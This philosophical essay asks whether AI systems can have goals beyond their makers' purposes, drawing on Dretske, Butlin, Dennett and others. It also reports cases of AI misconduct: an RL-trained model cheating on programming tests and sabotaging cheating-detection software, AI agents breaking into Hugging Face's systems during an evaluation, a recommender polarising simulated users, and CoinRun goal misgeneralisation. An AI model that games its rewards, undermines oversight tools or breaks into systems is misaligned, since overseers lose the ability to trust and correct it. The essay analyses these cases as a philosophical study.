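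Barandiaran and colleagues have a more promising answer: what maintains itself doesn't have to be a body. Habits and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves, and an agent's norms can come from the need to keep these going. Each cigarette, for example, strengthens the habit that leads to the next one, even while it damages the smoker's lungs. Perhaps the hunger striker is likewise maintaining her identity as someone who won't give in.

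But if habits can supply norms, the advertising system might have some too, and Barandiaran and colleagues already hold that life is enough for agency but not necessary for it. Suppose the system starts showing running shoes to a certain group of users. It collects clicks from them, gets better at predicting when they will click on running shoes, and so shows them more. This pattern sustains itself in roughly the way a habit does. One could object that the smoker's habit belongs to a living body and the system's doesn't. But that objection makes the body's survival what matters again, and the hunger striker is still a counterexample to that view.

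It may be better to treat self-maintenance as an account of what is good for an organism, and to explain its goals in another way. The word "norm" can mean either what a system needs or what it is trying to get. A smoker, for example, needs clean air but is trying to get a cigarette. An advertising system may need nothing, in the sense that nothing is good or bad for it, and still be trying to get clicks. Its lack of needs would matter a great deal to whether we should care about its welfare, but it wouldn't show that the system has no goals.

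### A system that has to earn its keep

Taken literally, the self-maintenance view seems to imply that the advertising system has goals of its own, because the system's continued existence depends on getting clicks. In the earlier example, every thousand showings brought in $25 and cost $10. If revenue is proportional to clicks, a fall in clicks of more than 60% would push revenue below cost, and the company would presumably switch the system off before long.

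The usual reply is that people maintain the system, which doesn't mend its own servers or pay for its electricity. The kitten is in the same position, because it depends on its mother for the warmth it needs.

But plenty of agents rely on others for their upkeep. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine and the staff who run it, and a tapeworm lives on food its host has digested. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves say that no agent develops or survives without a web of relations to other things. The reply has to be that the patient and the tapeworm still do much of their own upkeep by constantly rebuilding their tissues, and that the advertising system does nothing comparable.

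To have a goal, something must also act when it falls short of it. A farmer may keep a dairy cow only as long as she gives enough milk, so her existence depends on her yield. But giving milk isn't her goal, because she does nothing to raise the yield when it drops.

Unlike the cow, the advertising system adjusts its behaviour, but the threat of being switched off doesn't affect how it does so. If managers promised to run the system for ever, or arranged to delete it on Friday, it would choose the same advertisements. Clicks keep it running only because the managers have decided that it must cover its costs.

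When the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards something it can't eat, it isn't responding to a benefit either. Natural selection favoured its receptors because following their signals usually led to food, much as managers keep the versions of a program that usually make money.

The bacterium and the system still differ in what happens after they succeed. The bacterium uses the sugar it reaches to grow and reproduce, while the money from the system's clicks goes to the company. This is probably the best argument for saying that the bacterium's goal is its own in a way that the system's is not. But it isn't obvious why what happens after success should determine whether either was pursuing anything beforehand.

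### A machine that looked after itself

Suppose engineers built a solar-powered machine that mined ore, made its own replacement parts, including its chips, and moved when dust settled on its panels. If it stopped doing these things, it would gradually fall apart. The machine seems to meet all three conditions in *Defining Agency*. Being built by people would not disqualify it, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent may owe its origin and development to a community of other agents.

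Jaeger would probably accept such a machine, though he thinks nobody is close to building one. A simulation of a self-producing cell would not be enough, because the simulated cell doesn't build the computer it runs on. He thinks a program would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals, and he expects any truly general artificial intelligence to come out of a biology laboratory. Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, argue that organisms use chance at every level, from the channels in their cell membranes to their decisions, and that an artificial agent would have to do the same. If somebody achieved this, they say, the distinction between living and artificial things would collapse. For all these writers, the obstacle is how machines work, and a machine that overcame it could be an agent even though it had makers.

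Soto and Sonnenschein set stricter conditions. They think that an organism is essentially historical, meaning that it comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously, and that agency can't be separated from the particular materials of living things. The solar-powered machine has no parent and is made of the wrong materials, so on their view it would not be an agent however well it maintained itself.

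The requirement of a parent is hard to defend. The first cells can't have come from earlier organisms, and if they behaved like their descendants, it would be strange to deny them agency for that reason. If the solar-powered machine built a copy of itself, the copy would come from an earlier machine of the same kind, and it would be just as strange if the copy could have goals of its own but the original could not. The requirement about materials doesn't have this problem, but it would exclude a machine made of steel and silicon even if nobody had designed it.

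So the self-maintenance view doesn't support step 3 as it stands. The robot that lightning assembled in a scrapyard had no maker, but it fails the test if it can't renew its own parts. The bacterium that scientists put together molecule by molecule passes, even though somebody wanted it to swim towards sugar. A defender who adopts the view can still deny that today's advertising systems are agents, but can't give their makers' intentions as the reason.

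The view also has an awkward consequence for advertising systems. Chai and Railton imagine AI assistants that acquire resources and come to operate without human control. An advertising program might similarly keep its earnings, rent its own servers, and pay technicians to repair them. It would not make its own parts, but it might count as keeping itself going on the broader understanding of self-maintenance, which extends to habits. Getting clicks would then be its own goal, even if it chose advertisements using the same code as a system that a company ran for profit.

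## Goals that AI systems acquire in training

The advertising program that keeps itself going is imaginary, but a system may acquire a goal nobody gave it in a more ordinary way, through training. Engineers choose what to reward, but they don't write the behaviour that results. If a trained system ended up pursuing something its makers never wanted, step 1 of the derivative-agency argument would be false even in its repaired version, which says that a system has its purposes only because some people want something from it.

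### Triggers and wiring

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), offers a way to describe what training contributes. A triggering cause explains why a behaviour happened when it did, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger led to that behaviour rather than to something else. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, gives the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

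Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that someone, perhaps years earlier, wired the thermostat to the heating. If they had wired it to the washing machine, the cold would have started that instead. Critics of AI agency who say that people arranged for a machine to behave as it does are naming a structuring cause, and they are right about thermostats.

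*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates Dretske's view with a bird that explores its surroundings, pecks at a red pellet and finds it tasty. A connection forms between the visual state that red pellets produce and the act of pecking, so the sight of a pellet now triggers a peck. The structuring cause of this behaviour is the bird's own past success. Dretske thinks the visual state has become something like a belief that there is a red pellet ahead, since it controls the pecking because it accompanied red pellets in the past. On his theory, behaviour counts as action only if learning has set it up in this way. That excludes the thermostat, and also the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because evolution, not learning, produced that response.

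The click predictor in an advertising system seems closer to the bird. Suppose it gives a high estimate whenever someone who has looked at running shoes opens the site on a phone in the evening. The engineers chose the type of network, the training objective and the rule for adjusting the network's numbers. But they would have made the same choices if those users had hated evening advertisements, and the estimate would then have been low. So the record of past clicks explains this particular connection, while the engineers' choices explain the more general fact that the network adjusts itself to fit clicks at all. Ludwig points out that a structuring cause is always relative to a particular effect, so both explanations can be correct.

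The defender can reply that the bird already liked food, whereas the engineers not only arranged the predictor's training but also decided what would count as success. The bird's eating is still its own, even if an experimenter put out the pellets so that it would learn to eat them. On this view, past success explains only *how* a trained system pursues a goal that people chose for it.

Despite his suggestion to Dennett about artefacts that learn, Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions artificial networks that learn.

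Ludwig rejects Dretske's theory for people too. If you became convinced that a woman had come into existence five minutes ago, you could still explain why she opened the window by saying that she wanted fresh air. That explanation doesn't depend on a history of learning, so Ludwig concludes that people don't cite structuring causes when they give ordinary explanations of action. He also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. A man who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, and it is hard to see how training in one response could have given his belief its content. If Ludwig is right, learning is not what makes something an agent, and it is unclear why having a designer in its history should stop a system from being one.

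### Acting for the sake of what comes next

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust its connections. A pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions. It has the function of sorting pictures, as the heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal.

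Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in ways that Butlin thinks matter. The system receives a reward instead of the right answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, it must learn to reach situations where it can get large rewards, even if the steps on the way earn no reward.

One standard method, Q-learning, works by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action the algorithm calculates an error and adjusts the estimate to reduce it:

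error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a system in a corridor can either take a sweet worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a jewel worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment halves the error.

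The first time the system opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. When it takes the jewel, the error is 10 and the estimate for taking the jewel rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the sweet can never exceed 1, so the system will now favour the door, although opening it has never earned a point.

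Butlin proposes that this is what makes something an agent. Learning must have shaped some of its responses, and the learning must have been sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs, in a way that tends to bring more of a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. The system then opens the door *because of* where the door leads. This criterion sorts machines in some unexpected ways:

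- A reinforcement-learning system remains an agent after engineers have frozen it, because its past learning still explains what it does.
- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.
- A language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because in training its predictions have no effect on the text that follows. A chatbot that chose its replies for where they would take the conversation could be one.

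By this standard, the advertising system in the earlier example is not an agent. Its predictor learns from recorded answers, as AlexNet did, and its auction handles each showing separately. Crook's video recommender would qualify as an agent because it learns by reinforcement. Both systems exist because companies want profit, so if Butlin is right, the owner's motive has no bearing on which of them is an agent.

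Butlin's reliance on history has counterintuitive consequences. Engineers could record a reinforcement-learning system's behaviour and train a second system on the records to imitate it, in the way AlexNet learned its labels. The two would make the same moves, but Butlin says only the original would be an agent, because only its training responded to the results of its moves. He accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first either, which will seem wrong to anyone who sided with Searle about that case.

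Dennett asked Dretske why learning should be required when evolution or design could set up the same connections. Butlin accepts the requirement without fully defending it. He thinks that without it thermostats and plants would count as agents, though he calls this reply unsatisfying. His own second condition seems to exclude the thermostat anyway, since it wasn't trained in a way that took account of the effects of its outputs. A robot programmed to take the best route through a maze is a harder case. It acts for the sake of what comes next, and Butlin excludes it only because it hasn't learned.

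Butlin also doesn't ask who chose the reward. Usually an engineer did, which is enough for Barandiaran and colleagues to rule the system out as an agent. On Butlin's account, an agent doesn't need purposes of its own, which is a reason to reject step 3, but he doesn't show that training can produce a purpose nobody intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

The classic evidence for this comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used the video game CoinRun. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing. The team used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play. A program generated the levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a series of moves. In every training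 level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

The team then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged the enemies and got over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In training, going for the coin and going right had earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions a system competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to train.

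The scores alone would not reveal this, because a character that runs straight through a level will often hit the coin by accident. A follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a network in the same way on 100,000 levels. The network got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

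Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the network was heading for the wall or simply going right. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going.

The makers could have prevented the result with a small change to the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the network's behaviour in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a network trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

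Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin's position to see whether the network would learn a habit like going right, so it would be slightly misleading to say that nobody intended it to. But *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the right-hand end as the coin's default position. Someone who trained a network on the ordinary game, wanting only a good coin collector, would probably have produced the same habit and might never have noticed.

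Another of the team's games bears on Popa's claim that the goals AI systems set for themselves are sub-goals of what their designers want. The network had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The network went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected. Collecting keys had started as a means to opening chests, but the network continued when it no longer helped. There was no such evidence in the case of Facebook's skewed delivery of job advertisements, which would presumably have changed once it stopped getting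 clicks.

Langosco and colleagues compare these results with evolution, which favoured whatever left more descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love. A couple who go out for a good dinner still have a goal, even though the meal won't give them children.

### A recommender that changed its users' tastes

A system can also do something its makers never asked for while pursuing exactly the goal they chose. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and is rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulated users could also be polarised, so that seeing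 an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later. Studies of social media suggested this effect, though the simulation greatly simplified it.

The recommender had no direct information about users' tastes, only a record of what it had shown each user and what they had clicked on. Trained by Q-learning, it developed a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't change centrists' tastes in this way, so it showed them what they liked.

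Sacrificing clicks in the second quarter makes sense because it can lead to more clicks later. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If 15 left-wing articles follow, and later clicks count as much as earlier ones, showing the right-wing article increases total expected clicks as long as it raises the chance of a click on each later article by more than 0.3 ÷ 15 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

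Kasirzadeh and Evans define this kind of exploitation by comparing the real system with a copy given the same training in a world where articles don't affect people's tastes. If the copy would recommend something different in at least one situation, the real system is exploiting its influence on users. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on how we choose to describe the system. It also fits Butlin's account, on which an agent's outputs occur because of what they lead to.

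Still, people chose the recommender's goal, which was to get clicks. Nobody told it to polarise users, but polarising them was a means to that goal, and the way it treated centrists suggests that it polarised users only where this increased clicks. A crude alternative, which recommended articles at random for the first ten and then stuck to whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. But training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when Kasirzadeh and Evans reran it. Because they had built the effect on users into the simulation, the experiment can't show whether real recommenders polarise real people.

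### Cheating and what came with it

More recent evidence comes from language models, which developers now often train by reinforcement learning after teaching them to predict text. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program quit early in a way that the testing software recorded as a pass.

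The model learned to cheat because cheating earned the reward. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways. For example, when the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting this kind of cheating, in 12% of attempts it tried to make the software less effective. It had received no reward for sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

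The cheating and the sabotage bear differently on step 1. Cheating got the model more of what its makers had rewarded, though they wanted working programs. The sabotage is harder to trace to anything they chose, but it may not be a single new goal. The effect of telling the model that cheating was acceptable suggests that the model may have picked up something more like a character, since someone who cheats against the rules is more likely to do other bad things than someone who cheats with permission.

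In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had given to a large number of them. The incident was not part of any planned study of unintended goals. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported on it in August. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

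The agents appeared to competently pursue something other than the task OpenAI had set them, but they may have studied the scorer only because knowing how it works helps to get a high score. To tell whether they sought this knowledge for its own sake, we would need to know whether they would have kept looking when it couldn't affect their results. The experiment with keys and chests provides that kind of test, which an incident usually doesn't.

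### Broken, or after something else?

Defenders of the derivative-agency argument will say that all these systems were simply faulty. A network that runs past the coin, like a clock that loses ten minutes a day, has failed to do what its makers wanted. On this view, we can call this a failure only because we know what people wanted, so the makers' purpose is still the only one involved.

The makers' purposes do determine what counts as a malfunction, but a system can fail at its intended task by succeeding at another. A guide dog that drags its owner into a butcher's shop fails as a guide but succeeds at finding meat, whereas a slow clock doesn't succeed at anything.

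Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate goal misgeneralisation from failures of capability, in which a network dies or gets stuck. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, although they accept that bugs are one way people lose control of software. The cases in this table differ on both points.

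| Case | Did it fail at its makers' goal? | Did it competently pursue something else? |
|---|---|---|
| A CoinRun character falls into lava | Yes | No |
| The network runs past the moved coin | Yes | Apparently, going right |
| The network collects useless keys | Partly, since it opened chests later than it needed to | Apparently, collecting keys |
| The simulated recommender polarises users | No, it got clicks | Only as a means to clicks |
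| Anthropic's model weakens the cheating detector | Yes | Possibly, though it is unclear what |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | They went beyond the task | Apparently, learning how the scorer worked, perhaps as a means |

The coin and the keys are therefore the best evidence against step 1, even though they are the oldest cases and involve very simple systems. The designers' plans explain why there was a game, a reward and a network. But in the ordinary version of CoinRun, nobody would have intended to make a network that favours reaching the right-hand side of the screen over getting coins. So if going right was one of the network's purposes, it wasn't derived from the designers' purposes.

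A defender who likes Millikan's theory can give a better version of the malfunction reply. Running to the right survived training because it led to coins, so its function is to get coins. The network that runs past a coin is then like *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical it can barely use. A behaviour that used to work has misfired, and the network has not acquired a new purpose. Butlin's account supports the same conclusion, because it ties a system's goals to the feedback that shaped it, and that feedback came from the coin.

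This seems a reasonable account of the *function* of running right, but it describes what the network does less well. The character gets past obstacles we put in its way and carries on to the right, but its route hardly changes if we move the coin. Someone who assumed it was after coins would keep predicting its movements wrongly. As with the reversed Menace, what the behaviour is for is a separate question from what the system pursues, and the advertising system looked like an agent because of what it pursued.

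### When the goal is only in the description

The defender can still deny that going right was a purpose at all. Langosco and colleagues say that the network *appears* to optimise something other than its reward, and that other goals might also explain its behaviour. They apply a formal test for telling agents from other systems, but in a simpler game. Chan and colleagues similarly define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts "as if" somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular objective. A system could act that way without having a goal in any fuller sense.

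In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett thinks we should give up talking about a system's goals when one mechanism accounts for everything it does. For example, a thermostat's switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F, and this explains all of the thermostat's behavior. Bennett concludes that it is then false, even if interesting, to say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68°F.

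The CoinRun network is more complicated than a thermostat, since an enemy and a gap call for different moves. But it fails Bennett's test if a single simple rule produces all its movements, because "it is trying to get to the right" is then just our summary of that rule. It passes if the movements come from many different processes that have nothing in common except that they bring the character to the right, because the description then gives information that a list of the processes would leave out.

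What Langosco and colleagues found inside the network weakens the case that it had a goal. One part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor learns from these estimates during training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level, just before the wall, and seeing a coin didn't noticeably change them. But when the wall was permeable, the actor went straight past the place the critic rated most highly. So the network's behavior didn't match the estimates that come closest to valuing an outcome. A person who kept walking past the house she most wanted to reach would seem to be acting from habit or absent-mindedness. The network clearly falls short of Dung's more demanding kind of goal-directedness, which requires a system to use its estimates of value in choosing what to do.

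These doubts don't restore step 1, because they apply equally to a network that behaves as its makers hoped. Suppose engineers scatter the coins during training and get a second network that reliably collects them. If "it goes right" was only our description of the first network, "it goes after coins" may be only our description of the second. The engineers' intention gives the second network a function that the first failed to perform, but it doesn't make running towards coins any more of a pursuit than running to the right.

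## Whether talk of AI agency is a metaphor

According to the last part of step 4, talk of what an AI system wants or tries to do is a metaphor for patterns of causes that people arranged. If so, we should be able to explain whatever such talk explains just as well by what the makers intended and how the mechanism works. We can do this for a ventriloquist's dummy. When it complains of thirst, we can explain every word by what the ventriloquist means to say and how the levers in the dummy's head work, without supposing that the dummy is thirsty.

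Claims about the advertising system are harder to paraphrase. Suppose it shows a user advertisement A on Monday and advertisement B on Tuesday. It switched because similar users ignored A on Monday, so it lowered its estimate of A's value. On both days the company wanted profit, and its engineers intended the system to show whichever advertisement had the higher expected value. These intentions can't explain the switch, since they would have been the same if the system had kept showing A.

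A defender can accept this, because the estimate is part of the mechanism. But then the mechanism explains the switch by itself, and the makers' intentions matter only as a structuring cause, which explains why the system has that mechanism. Whether talk of agency is a metaphor then depends on whether describing the mechanism makes such talk unnecessary.

### Stances and patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expect it to act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace what its circuits will do,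 but can look for the best move and expect the computer to make it.

We could take the intentional stance towards almost anything. In one of Dennett's examples, we treat a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. Dennett's later definition therefore requires an intentional system to be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance.

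Some critics took Dennett to mean that beliefs are convenient fictions. He replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) with a picture made of 900 dots, in which black squares alternate with white ones but some dots are the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, we can send the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions. Ten bits can number 1,024 places, so the nine positions take 90 bits, and the rule adds a little more. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, even if nobody has noticed it. If half the dots are wrong at random, no shorter description is available and the pattern is gone.

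"It goes after clicks" is a short description of this kind. It is wrong about some showings, such as when the platform holds an advertisement back to spread out its budget, but it covers millions of auctions that would otherwise take a long list to record. The test also doesn't depend on who arranged the dots, since a pattern that a printer made on purpose compresses just as well as one that an ink spill left by chance.

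Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A "glider" is a pattern of five switched-on cells that reappears one step along the diagonal every four turns. No cell ever moves, and the rule for single cells explains everything on the grid, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict that a glider will be 100 steps away after 400 turns if it meets nothing on the way. People often put gliders on the grid deliberately, which doesn't make the pattern any less real.

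### When an explanation is hard to do without

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts most of this but thinks Dennett makes agency depend too much on the observer. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is what makes something an intentional system, whereas List treats it as evidence. He compares it to his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive but isn't what his ability consists in. If treating a system as an agent explains it well, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, we have reason to believe it really is one. List draws a parallel with gravity, which we believe in because theories that assume it explain so much.

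List considers the objection that talk of AI agents is a useful heuristic, but that these systems are really just mechanisms. He answers that the same system can be correctly described at several levels. A person is also a biophysical system, and for some medical purposes that is the right description, but a political scientist couldn't use it to explain why the person voted as they did. An account of someone's neurons doesn't make an account of their reasons false, and List sees no grounds for treating software differently.

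List doesn't think every machine qualifies. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move that its objective function rates highest, but he thinks we can explain its play equally well by a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. He says much the same of thermostats. He would attribute choice-making agency only where doing so gives a clearly better explanation, or where a system is so complex that other explanations aren't practical. In a footnote he admits that if we need the objective function to write down the chess computer's fixed rule, the explanation by that rule may still involve a decision.

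The advertising system is a borderline case by this standard. The auction rule is simple enough to explain without mentioning what the system wants. The predictor is much harder to explain. Engineers could list all its numbers and still not know why it now gives A a 1.5% chance of a click from a certain group. A more useful explanation is that it estimates how likely such people are to click, and more of them have clicked lately. So "the system expects a click" seems easier to justify than "the system wants a click". The case for attributing goals is much stronger for an AI agent that works on a programming task for hours and changes its plan several times.

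None of these verdicts depends on the makers' intentions. If we don't say that the chess computer wants to win, we describe it with a rule about positions instead, and that rule doesn't mention the programmer either.

### Useful but false

A description can be useful without being true. Navigators can reliably find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although no such sphere exists. Perhaps the advertising system's goals are also useful to assume but not real.

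Researchers who study what they call "as-if" agency leave this possibility open. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were one. It studies such systems whether or not the sceptics are right that they lack something important. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that the stance is optional and that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents, even in principle, by checking whether a system's behaviour is the best way to perform some task.

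Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, defines agency in two ways that he regards as essentially equivalent. An AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, or to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. But whether a description is useful depends on who is using it. A child who knows nothing about thermostats may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room warm, and a heating engineer may not, although the thermostat is equally adaptable in both cases. The second definition seems the better one to rely on, because it doesn't depend on who is describing the system. By that standard the advertising system has some agency but not much, since it copes only with an advertising market.

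The navigators' sphere also differs from the system's goals. Modern astronomy explains why the sphere is useful, but nothing in that explanation corresponds to the sphere. The advertising system, however, contains click estimates and an auction rule, which perform much of the function we attribute to the system when we say it "expects" and "wants" things. Knowing how they work doesn't show that the system isn't pursuing clicks, just as knowing the chemistry of digestion doesn't show that nobody digests anything.

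Someone may still insist that real wanting needs a conscious feeling, but that objection doesn't depend on who made the system.

The number of rival interpretations is a harder problem. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished "it goes for the coin" from "it goes right", but other descriptions still fitted. Experiments can rule out some interpretations, but they don't always leave only one. Dennett accepts this, and says in "Real Patterns" that two people can see different patterns in the same behaviour when there is no fact about which of them is right. There is probably some vagueness about what the advertising system is after, but that doesn't support the idea that it is really after whatever its owners want.

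### Holding the objective fixed

The switch from A to B suggests a way to test how much the builders' motive explains. Fix the system's objective, including its auction rule, and fix the data it has received. Then ask whether the motive makes any further difference to which advertisement it shows. If it doesn't,

P(output | objective, data, motive) = P(output | objective, data)

In words, someone who knows the objective and the data can't predict the output any better by learning the motive.

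Suppose a company seeking profit and a charity raising money for a hospital run copies of the same program on the same records. Both copies assign 3.0 cents to A and 2.5 cents to B, as in the earlier example after retraining, so both show A. The charity's copy would still show A even if its director secretly hoped to bankrupt her advertisers.

Researchers who model such systems usually leave out the motive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes one that chooses between political and apolitical posts. The model's three main variables are the post, the user's opinion and the number of clicks. The post affects the opinion, and both affect the clicks. Once we specify how the system chooses posts, we can work out what would happen if it chose differently, without a variable for why anyone wanted clicks.

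The equation fails for a ventriloquist's dummy. Its levers and what the audience has said so far don't determine its next remark, but what the ventriloquist wants to say does. The equation holds for a vending machine, so satisfying it isn't enough to make something an agent. Satisfying it does show that the advertising system isn't a puppet, whose owner's wishes guide each movement.

Over months, though, we can learn a good deal about a system's output from its owner's motive, even if we already know the system's original objective and everything users have done since. Suppose two companies start with identical systems in January. One needs money this quarter, while the other wants its users to stay for years. By June, each company's managers have changed its system several times. The impatient company's system might now have an 80% chance of putting an extra advertisement on a given page,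 and the patient company's system only a 30% chance.

Tech Policy Press' *It's not you, Juan, it's us* describes an example from Facebook in January 2021. The company was changing its News Feed, the stream of posts that users see, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that people didn't want politics and fighting to take over their experience. The day before, the team responsible for the ranking software had written that users decide what is meaningful to them. Both accounts are partly true, because users' behaviour changes what a given version of the software shows them, and executives decide when to change the version.

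Over months, the company's motive makes a difference only by changing the objective, the code or the data. A defender could say that this longer period is what matters, but the equation holds again in June if we fix June's version of the system instead of January's. The motive can explain why the system changed between January and June, but not why Tuesday's advertisement differed from Monday's.

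### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the physical and intentional stances into rival hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, we describe it directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, we describe it by a function that it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it is an agent, judging only by its behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

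They illustrate the method with an object moving around a simple grid. A much cruder example with invented numbers shows how it could apply to advertising. Suppose there are ten kinds of user, and the system always shows each kind either advertisement A or advertisement B. A device could follow any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tables that assign an advertisement to each kind of user, and we treat all the tables as equally likely. An agent is equally likely to be optimising clicks, sales, time on the site or advertisers' spending. We then observe that every kind of user gets the advertisement it clicks on more. Of these agents, only the click optimiser would produce that result.

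The probability of this behaviour is 1/4 if the system is an agent and 1/1,024 if it is a device, so the behaviour is 256 times as likely if the system is an agent. Even if we had started with only a 1% probability that it was an agent, that probability would now be about 72%.

The result depends heavily on which devices we consider likely. A fairer version would give more weight to simple tables, such as "always show B". A thermostat would then rate poorly as an agent, because a two-line table covers everything it does. This conclusion is consistent with List's view and with Bennett's view of thermostats.

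*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, there is almost nothing to compress. In the example, a single choice between A and B could never favour the agent hypothesis by more than 2 to 1. Second, the method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it isn't trying to. Similarly, an engineer could look up the ten click rates and write the best table by hand, and the table would behave exactly like the click optimiser until users' tastes changed.

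### What if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

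0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

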